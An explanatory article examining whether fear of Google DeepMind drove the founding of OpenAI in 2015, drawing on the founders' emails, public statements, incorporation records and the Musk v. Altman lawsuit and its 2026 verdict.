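# Fear of Google DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI in 2015

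## The claim, the people and the lawsuit

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Their long-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they used loosely for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

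According to the usual account, OpenAI's founders hurried to set up a rival to Google before it could build AGI and keep it for itself. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with much the same goal as OpenAI, in 2014. TIME (2026), reporting on the end of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, wrote that Musk helped found the lab because he worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. Some versions add that the founders set off the race they were afraid of losing.

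That account contains four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. The founders feared that Google would control AGI.
2. That fear caused the founding.
3. They founded the lab in haste.
4. The founding started a race, in which each lab moves faster, or takes less care, because it fears that another will get there first.

Letters from 2015 can establish whether the founders were afraid and what they feared. They wrote repeatedly about an "AGI dictatorship", their phrase for one person or company gaining lasting control through AGI. But they may have had other reasons for founding OpenAI, so proof that they were afraid is only weak evidence that fear caused them to act. Haste needs separate evidence too. The founders took 200 days to get from first proposal to announcement, and whether that was hasty depends on what they left undecided. They may also have hurried for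 reasons that had little to do with AGI, such as a researcher having a better job offer. The claim about a race concerns the consequences of founding OpenAI. If the big laboratories were already racing in 2015, the founders didn't start the race, even if they acted purely from fear.

### The people, and what Google owned

Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had invested in DeepMind and was among those who tried to buy it before Google did. Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a start-up investor that was originally going to house the new lab. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, which he left in 2015. Ilya Sutskever was a researcher at Google. The people on the other side were Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it, and Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive for most of 2015.

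OpenAI counts eleven co-founders. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote most of the founding letters that are now public, so statements about what "the founders" feared are in practice about some or all of those four.

By 2015 Google owned two of the strongest AI research groups in the world: Google Brain, where Sutskever worked, and DeepMind, which it had bought for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Google ran them separately until it merged them in 2023. DeepMind had made its name in 2013 with a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and beat human players at several of them. After the purchase Google set up an ethics board for AI but declined to reveal its members. Facebook, another rich employer, competed for the same small pool of researchers through Facebook AI Research (FAIR), so any argument about the founders' rivalry with corporate labs needs to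 account for Facebook as well as Google.

The main dates run as follows:

- 26 January 2014: Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind.
- 25 May 2015: Altman emails Musk to propose a lab that might build advanced AI before Google does.
- October 2015: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats the European champion Fan Hui at the board game Go by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional before. DeepMind announces the result only in January 2016.
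- 20 November 2015: Altman sends Musk a plan for a nonprofit called "YC AI". Musk replies within the hour that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator.
- 8 December 2015: OpenAI comes into legal existence.
- 11 December 2015: The founders announce it.

Sixteen months passed between Google's purchase of DeepMind and Altman's email, so the purchase alone cannot explain the timing of OpenAI's founding. AlphaGo's victory, which later did much to make DeepMind famous, was not yet public when OpenAI launched.

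### What it takes to call something a driver

A driver is a cause without which OpenAI would not have been founded, or would have been founded at a different time or in a different form. To test a possible driver, we imagine 2015 without it and ask what would have been different.

OpenAI's existence, timing and form may have had different causes. Without fear of Google, Altman and Musk might never have started a lab, or they might have started one two years later, or in the same month but as an ordinary company. There is some evidence for the last possibility. In an exchange on 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Musk told Altman that the nonprofit structure did not seem optimal and that a standard corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

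Several drivers can be necessary at once. Suppose a chain announces a new bookshop in a small town, and a resident decides to open an independent one so that the chain will not have all the trade. She has no savings, so her sister lends her the money. Both the chain's announcement and the loan were necessary for her shop to open, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause or what percentage of the shop each explains.

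If a bank also offers her the full sum, the shop still opens when only the sister or only the bank refuses. Neither lender passes the test individually, although the shop needed a loan from one of them. When there are back-ups like this, it makes sense to test the whole group by removing all the loans at once, in which case the shop doesn't open.

Besides fear of Google, the possible causes of OpenAI's founding are the ambition to build AGI, competition for researchers and the need for money. Competition for researchers includes counteroffers, in which an employer offers better pay to keep or win back someone who has accepted a job elsewhere. Donors first made pledges, which are public promises of money that they might or might not pay. Any of these causes could have been necessary alongside fear, though some may have been replaceable. For example, a lab can look for another donor if it loses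 one, but it may be unable to replace its only famous scientist.

The founders also didn't all need to have the same motive. If the lab could not have started without Musk, and Musk would not have joined without his fear of Google, then that fear helped cause the lab's founding, even if his partners cared mainly about building AGI. The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful because another rich backer might have taken Musk's place.

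Nobody can rerun 2015 to test the claim, so all the evidence is indirect. The most useful evidence is letters, messages and records from the time, whose writers did not yet know how things would turn out. These deserve more weight than the memories of people who have since fallen out and sued each other. But someone writing to a wealthy man in the hope of his support has every reason to dwell on what already worries him, so an alarming sentence in a proposal may reflect the reader's fears as much as the writer's. Actions that required people to give something up are harder to explain away.

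### How the letters became public

Most of the founders' letters would probably still be private if Musk had not sued OpenAI and its executives. He filed the suit in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and brought the dispute to federal court that August, where the case became *Musk v. Altman*.

OpenAI was the first to publish emails. Its post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) appeared on 5 March 2024, five days after the original suit, under the names of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders, and included a handful of emails chosen to support its side. A much larger set, including Altman's email of 25 May 2015, came out through court filings in November 2024. OpenAI responded on 13 December with a second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which contained the exchange about "YC AI" and a long series of messages from 2016 and 2017. The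 last and largest release was the trial exhibits, the numbered documents that the parties put before the court in April and May 2026.

The parties to a lawsuit therefore selected nearly all of this material to win arguments about something else. For example, the timeline in OpenAI's December post begins in November 2015 because the company wanted to prove that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. A reader who relied on it for the founders' motives would miss the six months in which they decided to go ahead. Several of the letters in the post are also partly blacked out.

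Another problem is that neither side had much reason to play down the threat from Google. A noble founding purpose would make OpenAI's later turn to profit look worse, which would help Musk's case. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind. A trial is good at testing the points on which the parties disagree, and the two sides may not have disagreed about Google's importance in 2015.

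### What Musk alleged and what the court decided

Musk's main allegation was that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. He said he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. He said the two men had turned it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge and enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, of helping them. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. It said he sued because he could not have sole control of OpenAI, which now competed with his own AI company, xAI.

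Musk's complaint of November 2024 listed 26 claims. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to throw out the case and sent it to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk dropped his fraud allegations on the eve of the trial, and Fortune (2026) reported that only two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went forward. He sought as much as $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Altman's removal from the board.

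Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years from when he should have known of the alleged wrong. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained that the jury's role was advisory, which left the decision to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Local News Matters reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed, because there was no longer any breach for Microsoft to have assisted.

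The verdict does not establish why anyone founded OpenAI. The verdict form, which The Decoder reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline and did not rule on the allegations. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, described such a ruling as "a statement about timing, not purpose". Even a verdict on the allegations would have helped little, because the jurors would have had to decide what Altman and Brockman owed to a donor, and they could have done that without judging how much the founders feared Google in 2015. The trial's useful evidence about the founding is in the exhibits and the founders' sworn testimony.

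Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers had already said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding. Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention that he has filed an appeal. The lawsuit is not quite over in her court, however. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported on 10 July in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his separate antitrust claims. Those claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, which began with an investment in 2019, more than three years after the founding.

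## What the founders wrote about Google in 2015

The founders' letters from 2015 are the best guide to their reasons for founding OpenAI, because when Altman first wrote to Musk about Google that May, they had no laboratory to defend or lawsuit to win.

But the founders settled a good deal in conversations that the emails don't record. Musk answered Altman's first email by suggesting they talk. The next published email between them came thirty days later and sets out a nearly complete plan, so they had presumably talked in between. According to Musk's state-court *Complaint* (2024), he had already begun hosting dinners on ways to counter Google, after the company bought DeepMind.

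The letters also became public in pieces. Musk's lawyers cited Altman's plan of 24 June 2015 when the lawsuit began in February 2024. The copy in The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* leaves out three of the five people who were to govern the lab, so Altman appears to propose a group of five consisting of "you, and me". His email of 25 May 2015, which gave his reason for wanting a lab, became public more than eight months after the lawsuit began, so people could at first read his plan but not his reason for it.

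### The email of 25 May

Altman sent the email at 9:10 in the evening under the subject line "question". It is a little over a hundred words long in the transcription that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* made from the court document, and most of it is a short argument:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".
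3. So perhaps Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

He thought he could get many of the top fifty or so people to work on it. The technology could belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the staff could be paid like people at a successful start-up. He added that the lab would obey and actively support all regulation.

Even if Altman was right in the first step of his argument that AI couldn't be stopped altogether, governments or companies might still have slowed it down or made it safer. He believed this himself, since he had called for regulation on his blog only a few months earlier.

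In the second step, Altman gave no reason for preferring someone other than Google. He may have feared that Google would build AGI carelessly and lose control of it, or that it would succeed and keep the power for itself. A rival lab could help prevent a monopoly even if it finished a close second, but it would help with carelessness only if it were more careful than Google and still finished first. The email is compatible with both worries, and the founders never quite chose between them in 2015.

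The third step further assumes that the new lab would be a better owner of AGI than Google and would have a real chance of getting there first. Altman offered the nonprofit in support of the first assumption and the fifty researchers in support of the second. The step also assumes that a new competitor wouldn't make Google hurry, but he wrote nothing about that. The omission is more striking because he chose the Manhattan Project as his comparison. That was the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and its founders' great fear was that Germany would get one first.

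"Someone other than Google" also describes nearly everybody. Facebook would qualify, as would a university or a government, so the argument supports helping any of them as much as it supports a lab at Y Combinator. Altman skipped other options too:

- **Joining or influencing DeepMind.** People who worried about how Google would use AGI could have tried to gain a say from the inside. Musk was unusually well placed for this, having invested in DeepMind and known Hassabis since 2012.
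- **Regulation alone.** Altman could have put his effort into laws that bound Google and everyone else. In the email, regulation is something for the new lab to support, not an alternative to having one.
- **Paying for safety research elsewhere.** Musk did this in the same year. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Massachusetts that works on dangers from powerful technologies, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

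Altman's email to Musk was only about a hundred words long, so it couldn't cover every option, and Musk already knew some of them from experience. Musk later said in his state-court complaint that he had repeatedly raised the dangers of AI with Page, tried to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands, and met President Obama in 2015 to argue for regulation, and that each effort had failed. He was writing as a plaintiff, though his attempt to buy DeepMind is well known. If his account is right, he had reasons to think a new lab was the best remaining choice. The published letters contain no sign that Altman had tried the alternatives himself.

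Musk replied two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation". He didn't comment on Google, or on any step of the argument.

### The plan of 24 June

Altman's next published letter, headed "AI lab", had five numbered points. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and describes the version released during the trial, which includes all the names.

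1. **Mission.** The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman thought a future in which many people held the power of AI seemed the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement".
2. **Size.** It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, California.
3. **Government.** A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Somebody else would run the team and probably wouldn't sit on the governing board. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.
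4. **Musk's part.** Altman hoped Musk would visit about once a month to talk about progress. If he had no time, his public support would still help with recruiting.
5. **The letter on regulation.** Altman had been planning a public letter about regulating AI. He now proposed to hold it back until the lab was under way.

The plan doesn't mention Google. The only hint of the rivalry is the word "first" in the mission, and someone who wanted to build AGI but was indifferent to Google could equally have written that out of ambition.

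Altman proposed a governing board of himself and four billionaires, including founders of Microsoft and Facebook, with the final say over the first AGI. He evidently didn't object to rich technologists as such, although a common version of the founding story has the founders worrying about AI in the hands of billionaires. He might have objected to Google in particular, or to any one person deciding alone. A board of five protects against a single ruler, but it falls far short of the widely distributed power in the plan's first point.

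The delay to the letter on regulation is one of the few places in the 2015 correspondence where building a lab and restraining AI conflicted. Altman had written earlier in the year that people should be able to agree on a regulatory strategy quickly, but in June he wanted to start the lab before publishing the letter. He could then release it with a message saying that, now that they were starting the lab, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk off the list of signatories and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out.

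That order is defensible, because a call for rules may be more persuasive when it comes from people the rules would bind. But someone mainly worried that somebody would build dangerous AI had little reason to delay the call. Waiting makes more sense for someone who mainly wanted to build AI, or who thought a good lab would do more than a letter.

Musk replied "Agree on all" that night, so it is unclear which of the five points he cared about. He had accepted the mission and the delay but had not yet committed any money. When Altman asked him for a large donation in October, Musk replied that they had to discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went wrong. By then Altman had suggested a safety board, with the two of them as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous.

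### "Freemind" and the neutral group

Musk made his clearest attack on DeepMind in a November 2015 email to Altman, in which he suggested naming the lab "Freemind". He wrote that the name would convey digital intelligence freely available to everyone, the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, in which whoever masters a magic ring can dominate the world. Musk was therefore worried that DeepMind would succeed and rule, which is a different worry from DeepMind losing control of a machine.

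In the same email, he also said that he would give the lab as much of his time as was useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla, and that it could use Tesla's enormous store of sensor data. He had apparently meant to stay in the background, but now thought he had to admit "real involvement", because he believed AI might be the biggest existential threat of the near future and that he should act on that belief. He kept one of these promises within weeks, when he publicly became co-chair.

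In The Verge's account, Altman replied with practical suggestions and did not mention DeepMind. He suggested sharing a building and lawyers with Y Combinator, and proposed calling the lab "Axon" or something connected with the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

On 22 November, Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the announcement, copying Altman, and explained how he wanted the lab to present itself. He hoped it would join the field as "a neutral group" that worked with many others, and would move the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought this was the best way for the lab to become a leading research institution, and that the announcement should appeal above all to researchers.

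Brockman's neutrality was partly a principle and partly a tactic. Many of the researchers he needed worked for the large companies or had friends there, and an attack on their employers could have put them off. So his letter isn't good evidence that he felt relaxed about Google, but it does make it harder to describe the whole group as united by alarm. Someone obsessed with beating DeepMind probably wouldn't have told Musk, of all people, that he wanted to stop talking about which company wins.

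Musk replied the same evening that the draft sounded good. He asked for it to be more neutral, by which he meant less centred on Y Combinator. He also wanted to announce much more than $100 million, so that the lab wouldn't sound hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. He mentioned Google there as a rich competitor alongside Facebook, not as a special threat.

Brockman's email linked to YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, an online draft that people could edit later, so Musk may have seen different wording. It does contain the $100 million figure he objected to, and it doesn't mention Google or DeepMind. Altman had used the Manhattan Project as his comparison in May, but the draft compares AGI to the International Space Station, as something that humankind should accomplish together and the world should own.

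### What they said in public

Altman wrote about the dangers of AI on his blog in early 2015, before he approached Musk. In *Technology predictions*, he mocked "otherwise smart people" who thought superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous, and in a two-part essay, *Machine intelligence*, he set out his own view. He called such intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the scenario he thought most likely, a machine wipes people out while pursuing some other goal because it doesn't care about them either way.

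He wanted governments to regulate AI by monitoring groups that were making progress, requiring safeguards during development and funding those that complied, especially for safety research. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones, because what happened with the first superhuman AI would be very important. In May he had assumed, but not stated, that it matters who is first.

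Altman didn't identify the bad guys. He wrote that the builders would probably be very smart people with a lot of resources, and that US companies would probably be involved. He was impressed by software that beat humans at video games it had never seen, using only the screen and the controls. That describes DeepMind's best-known work, but he didn't name DeepMind or its owner, Google.

Musk's early warnings were mostly about AI in general. He talked on CNBC in 2014 about the *Terminator* films and "scary outcomes", and Fortune (2017) reported that this worry had led him to invest in DeepMind. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that outthink people. Altman praised the same book in his essay, so the two men's fear of AI had a common source unrelated to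 Google. In October Musk gave the warning that Fortune headlined *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

Musk named DeepMind in late 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that was later deleted. He wrote that only people with direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could know how fast the field was moving, and that he expected a risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. International Business Times covered the comment after its deletion in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that he had meant it to be private.

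In this comment Musk cited DeepMind as evidence of how fast AI was advancing, and didn't accuse it of wanting to rule anybody. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a longer version in which he credits the leading AI companies with "great steps to ensure safety". He doubted that they could keep a superintelligence under control, but thought they recognised the danger. A year later he compared DeepMind's approach to Tolkien's ring.

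Musk's worry about Google became public in May 2015 through Ashlee Vance's biography of him. In a passage reproduced in Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, Musk told Vance he feared that Page might be building a fleet of intelligent robots that could destroy mankind. He considered Page a close friend with good intentions, but thought he was too trusting of machines and "could produce something evil by accident". Newspapers and websites reported the passage, including The Independent in *Elon Musk is worried that Google's robot army could accidentally turn evil* and the technology news site BGR, which ran it before the book came out. Anyone who followed the technology press could therefore have known about Musk's worry before Altman wrote to him on 25 May.

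OpenAI (2015) was more discreet in its announcement of 11 December, which didn't name Google, DeepMind or any other competitor. The closest it came was to say that, when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The announcement also promised value for everyone "rather than shareholders" and said that the lab expected to work with companies.

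Earlier drafts had opposed the concentration of AI a little more directly. On 8 December, Musk sent Altman an opening passage in which he wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". In his own version an hour later, Altman wrote that AI should not be concentrated in the hands of the few. In the published post, the founders wrote only that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. They may have preferred positive wording, or they may have been following Brockman's advice about neutrality in a text meant to attract researchers.

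Journalists supplied the companies' names. In its report on the launch, Fortune (2015) named Google alongside Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu as four companies where much AI research took place. It said the founders were apparently concerned about commercial interests guiding that research.

Altman was less guarded in an interview that he and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy for the launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay published six days later on Slate Star Codex, a blog about science and AI, quoted parts of the interview. In those passages, Altman mentioned Google twice, saying that OpenAI was not a for-profit company "like a Google" and that everyone would be able to use its AI, instead of "say, just Google". Both times, he chose Google as an example of a type. Musk spoke about wanting many AIs instead of a few and didn't name a company in the quoted passages.

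In 2015, the public could learn that Musk worried about Google and that OpenAI disliked the idea of one company controlling AI. But the launch announcement contained nothing like Altman's remark in May that someone other than Google should develop AI first, or Musk's comparison of DeepMind to a ring of power.

Slate Star Codex was unpersuaded by the public argument, and its criticism also applies to the private one. The essay argued that if superhuman AI might escape human control, spreading it widely lets the least careful developer set the pace. It considered a world run by Google hardly worth worrying about compared with the destruction of humanity. It also found it unclear whether the founders were trying to prevent fast or slow progress, or AI held by one company or by several. The founders' letters are ambiguous in the same way. In Vance's biography Musk feared an accident at Google,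 and in the "Freemind" email he feared DeepMind's success. Distributing AI freely addresses the fear of DeepMind's success but could make an accident more likely.

### Was the fear a sales pitch?

Altman needed Musk, and Musk was afraid of Google, so Altman may have named Google in May because he knew it would persuade him. Musk later made a similar claim. His first complaint, in February 2024, alleged only that Altman had "purported to share" his concerns about AGI. Musk's federal *Complaint* (2024), filed that August, went further. It alleged that Altman had preyed on Musk's humanitarian concern and "assiduously manipulated" him into co-founding a nonprofit that was supposed to be a counterweight to DeepMind. It called the whole idea the hook for a "long con".

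Several facts fit this suspicion. Musk's fear of Google was in the news that month. Altman had published thousands of words about dangerous AI without naming Google, even when describing DeepMind's work, and the first known document in which he singled the company out was addressed to Musk. He didn't explain what was wrong with Google, which makes sense if he knew Musk needed no explanation. The plan of 24 June shows how much Altman wanted Musk's support, since he would have settled for a public endorsement even if Musk did no work.

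The case that the fear was entirely pretended is much weaker. Altman publicly declared his fear of superhuman AI before he proposed a lab to Musk, and he thanked several people for reading the drafts, above all the AI researcher Dario Amodei. It would be odd to do all this just to prepare an email to one donor. And if, as he wrote, the first superhuman AI would matter enormously and a rich American company would probably help build it, then Google, which owned both DeepMind and Google Brain, was the obvious company to worry about.

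Altman did not keep playing on Musk's fear of Google. He left Google out of the June plan, and when Musk brought up DeepMind in November, he seems to have replied by talking about buildings and names. Someone trying to manipulate Musk would probably have made more of that chance, although by November Musk hardly needed more persuading.

Altman publicly criticised Google in the launch interview, at some risk of annoying people he hoped to recruit. But he was speaking alongside Musk, so the interview doesn't show what he said about Google when Musk wasn't listening. Better evidence would be a message from the spring of 2015 in which Altman expressed the same worry to someone who didn't share it and had no money to give.

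Later commentators have suspected salesmanship too, though not specifically about Google. In PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, published after the verdict in 2026, the journalist Rich Stanton described Musk as committed to a nonprofit that would work for the good of humanity. He wrote that Altman "absolutely leans into that" and repeatedly told Musk that OpenAI would be that kind of organisation. Stanton quoted promises about safety, the public good and freedom from financial obligations from Altman's 2015 letters. These are relevant to Musk's complaint about the nonprofit but don't show whether Altman exaggerated the danger from Google. Big Think's introduction to an interview with the reporter Karen Hao allowed that OpenAI's mission might reflect genuine fear, but still said it functioned as "a marketing ploy".

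People who ask for money usually begin with the reason most likely to appeal to the donor, and they may also believe it. What Altman wrote before he had anything to pitch to Musk is good evidence that he feared AI. The only evidence that he feared Google in particular is one sentence to Musk and two remarks made with Musk present, so that fear is plausible but unproven. The trial didn't help settle the question, because Musk dropped his fraud claims before it began.

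There is stronger evidence for Musk's own fear. He had tried to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands before Altman wrote to him, and he had described his worry about Page to a biographer. The accusation that Altman manipulated Musk depends on that fear being real, since naming Google could only have moved Musk if he was already afraid of it. Even if Altman was entirely cynical, fear of Google would still have helped bring in the lab's most important early backer.

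## How quickly OpenAI was put together

If fear of Google made the founders rush, what they built should show signs of it. Two hundred days is quick for founding a laboratory, but people can move quickly and still think hard about what matters. A founding is hasty when a deadline leads the founders to leave important choices open or make them without scrutiny. If they neglect those choices without a deadline, they are careless rather than hasty.

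By that test, the founders' late break with Y Combinator comes closest to being a rushed decision. They had discussed the nonprofit structure for months, and a deadline can't explain several other gaps in OpenAI's set-up, because they lasted long after the launch.

### From Y Combinator project to independent charity

The idea is slightly older than Altman's first email to Musk. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalled that before Brockman left Stripe, Altman told him Y Combinator had been thinking about "spinning up an AI lab". In June 2015 Altman said the project was going ahead, and about a month later he arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, California, with Brockman, Musk, Sutskever and several others. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) also dated the dinner to July, though Brockman dated it to August in another post.

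In Brockman's account, the guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could make it beneficial. They thought the organisation clearly had to be a nonprofit, so that no competing incentives would dilute its mission. They also discussed whether a new lab could attract the best researchers and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible". Brockman volunteered that night to work on the project full time.

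The founders then recruited people before they had settled what kind of organization they were hiring for. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, the founders had issued offers to the founding team by November, while they still meant to attach the lab to Y Combinator. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a 22 November email in which Brockman sent Musk the offer letter he had already been using. The research was less improvised, as the founders had a three-point technical plan by November, according to Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020).

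On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman sent Musk the plan for "YC AI". The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board, and it would announce plans to elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

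Musk wanted Y Combinator to support the lab but objected to it owning "what sounds like a subsidiary". He also thought that paying staff a nonprofit salary and Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives, and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity.

OpenAI later emphasized Musk's doubt about the nonprofit, but in another email that month, described by The Verge, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a plain tax-exempt charity that would put any surplus into its reserves. The Verge doesn't give the day, but Musk probably wrote the email around 22 November, because he began by praising a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman mentioned a phone call with Musk in his email of that date. If so, Musk dropped the idea of a company within days.

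The table shows how the legal form changed, both in the proposals and in fact.

| Date | Proposal or step | Link to Y Combinator |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2015 | Altman proposes a nonprofit, then a foundation that owns the technology | Y Combinator starts and houses the lab |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman proposes a Delaware nonprofit | The lab is called "YC AI" |
| 20 November 2015 | Musk proposes a company beside a nonprofit | Support only |
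| About 22 November 2015 | Musk proposes a plain charity | Staff may swap cash for Y Combinator or SpaceX stock |
| 8 December 2015 | OpenAI, Inc. becomes a Delaware nonprofit | Legally separate |
| March 2019 | The nonprofit announces a subsidiary that pays investors capped profits | None |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose | None |

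### The certificate and the bylaws

Jonathan Levy filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware at 2:22 p.m. on 8 December. Musk and Altman were still exchanging drafts of the announcement's opening that day. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), sent to California's charity regulator, includes a copy of the certificate. The address on the certificate, 335 Pioneer Way in Mountain View, was Y Combinator's, although Musk had insisted on independence.

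Under its short purpose clause, OpenAI was to "provide funding for research" and for developing and distributing AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would seek to open-source it (release it for anyone to use) "when applicable". The clause doesn't mention AGI or safety.

The Verge describes Exhibit 16 as the articles filed on 8 December 2015, but the much grander purpose in its summary, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, comes from a later version. In a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted both the original clause and the April 2020 amendment, which matches the text in The Verge. The amendment also replaced the aim of open-sourcing the technology with that of distributing it. A reader who relied on Exhibit 16 would think that the founders put this mission in the articles in 2015, more than four years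 before OpenAI did.

The original clause fits a body that pays for research better than a laboratory that does it. The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, also have an article on making grants. They do not contain the safety rule Altman had described to Musk. The directors had authority over everything the corporation did, so they could still have blocked a dangerous release, but the bylaws didn't require anyone to ask them first.

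The certificate and the bylaws also conflict over whether the corporation has members. It has none under the certificate, but the bylaws make the directors its members and give them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. The conflict doesn't seem to have caused any trouble, but it suggests that Levy filed the certificate before the founders had worked out how they would govern the lab.

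The founders also didn't set up the board that Altman had outlined. The 2017 registration form lists three directors, and Sutskever isn't among them. They are Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was OpenAI's president.

The founders sounded more certain in public. In the launch announcement, they wrote, "We believe the goal and the structure are right" (reproduced in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*, Future of Life Institute). OpenAI had received its certificate of incorporation three days earlier and would not have bylaws for another 24 days.

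### The missing recipient

American donors can usually deduct a gift from their taxes only if the recipient is tax-exempt. OpenAI applied for that status on 1 September 2016, 268 days after it was incorporated. That was longer than the founding had taken. The tax authorities approved it in about two months and backdated the exemption to 8 December 2015, the day of incorporation.

In the meantime, donors sent money for OpenAI to YC Org, a nonprofit connected with Y Combinator. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that doesn't yet have its own tax exemption, and takes legal control of the money. OpenAI's motion cites a 1968 tax ruling on the practice. New charitable projects often need such help, so launching without an exemption doesn't by itself show haste, though waiting nearly nine months to apply for one is harder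 to excuse.

The delay alarmed Musk. In a July 2016 exchange in The Verge's list of exhibits, his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him that they hadn't paid the first quarterly contribution on schedule because OpenAI "didn't have an entity in place". OpenAI had existed as a corporation for seven months by then, so Birchall presumably meant a tax-exempt one. Birchall also complained that OpenAI had taken a long time to apply. Musk asked whether this meant he had sent nothing, and wrote that his credibility was at stake. He calmed down when Birchall confirmed that the money had gone through another charity.

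The same exchange began when Clark asked to lend spare space in OpenAI's building to Y Combinator companies. Musk replied that he had had "very little bandwidth to think about the company" and was "a little worried that it is being managed as an extension of Y Combinator". He had demanded independence eight months earlier and evidently wasn't sure he had got it.

Besides defending the lab's independence, Musk wanted the spare space for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Like Altman, his co-chair, he was treating the lab partly as an extension of his other ventures. A month earlier, he had told Birchall to keep Altman off the lease, because Musk was personally liable for the rent and wanted people to view the place as "a Musk Foundation building".

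These administrative delays continued long after the launch, so the December 2015 deadline doesn't explain them. The founders may have had more important work to do. YC Org was still passing on Musk's gifts in June 2017, seven months after OpenAI received its own tax exemption. California requires charities to register within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI recorded its first assets on 7 January 2016, but the state didn't receive its form until 28 August 2017, more than eighteen months late.

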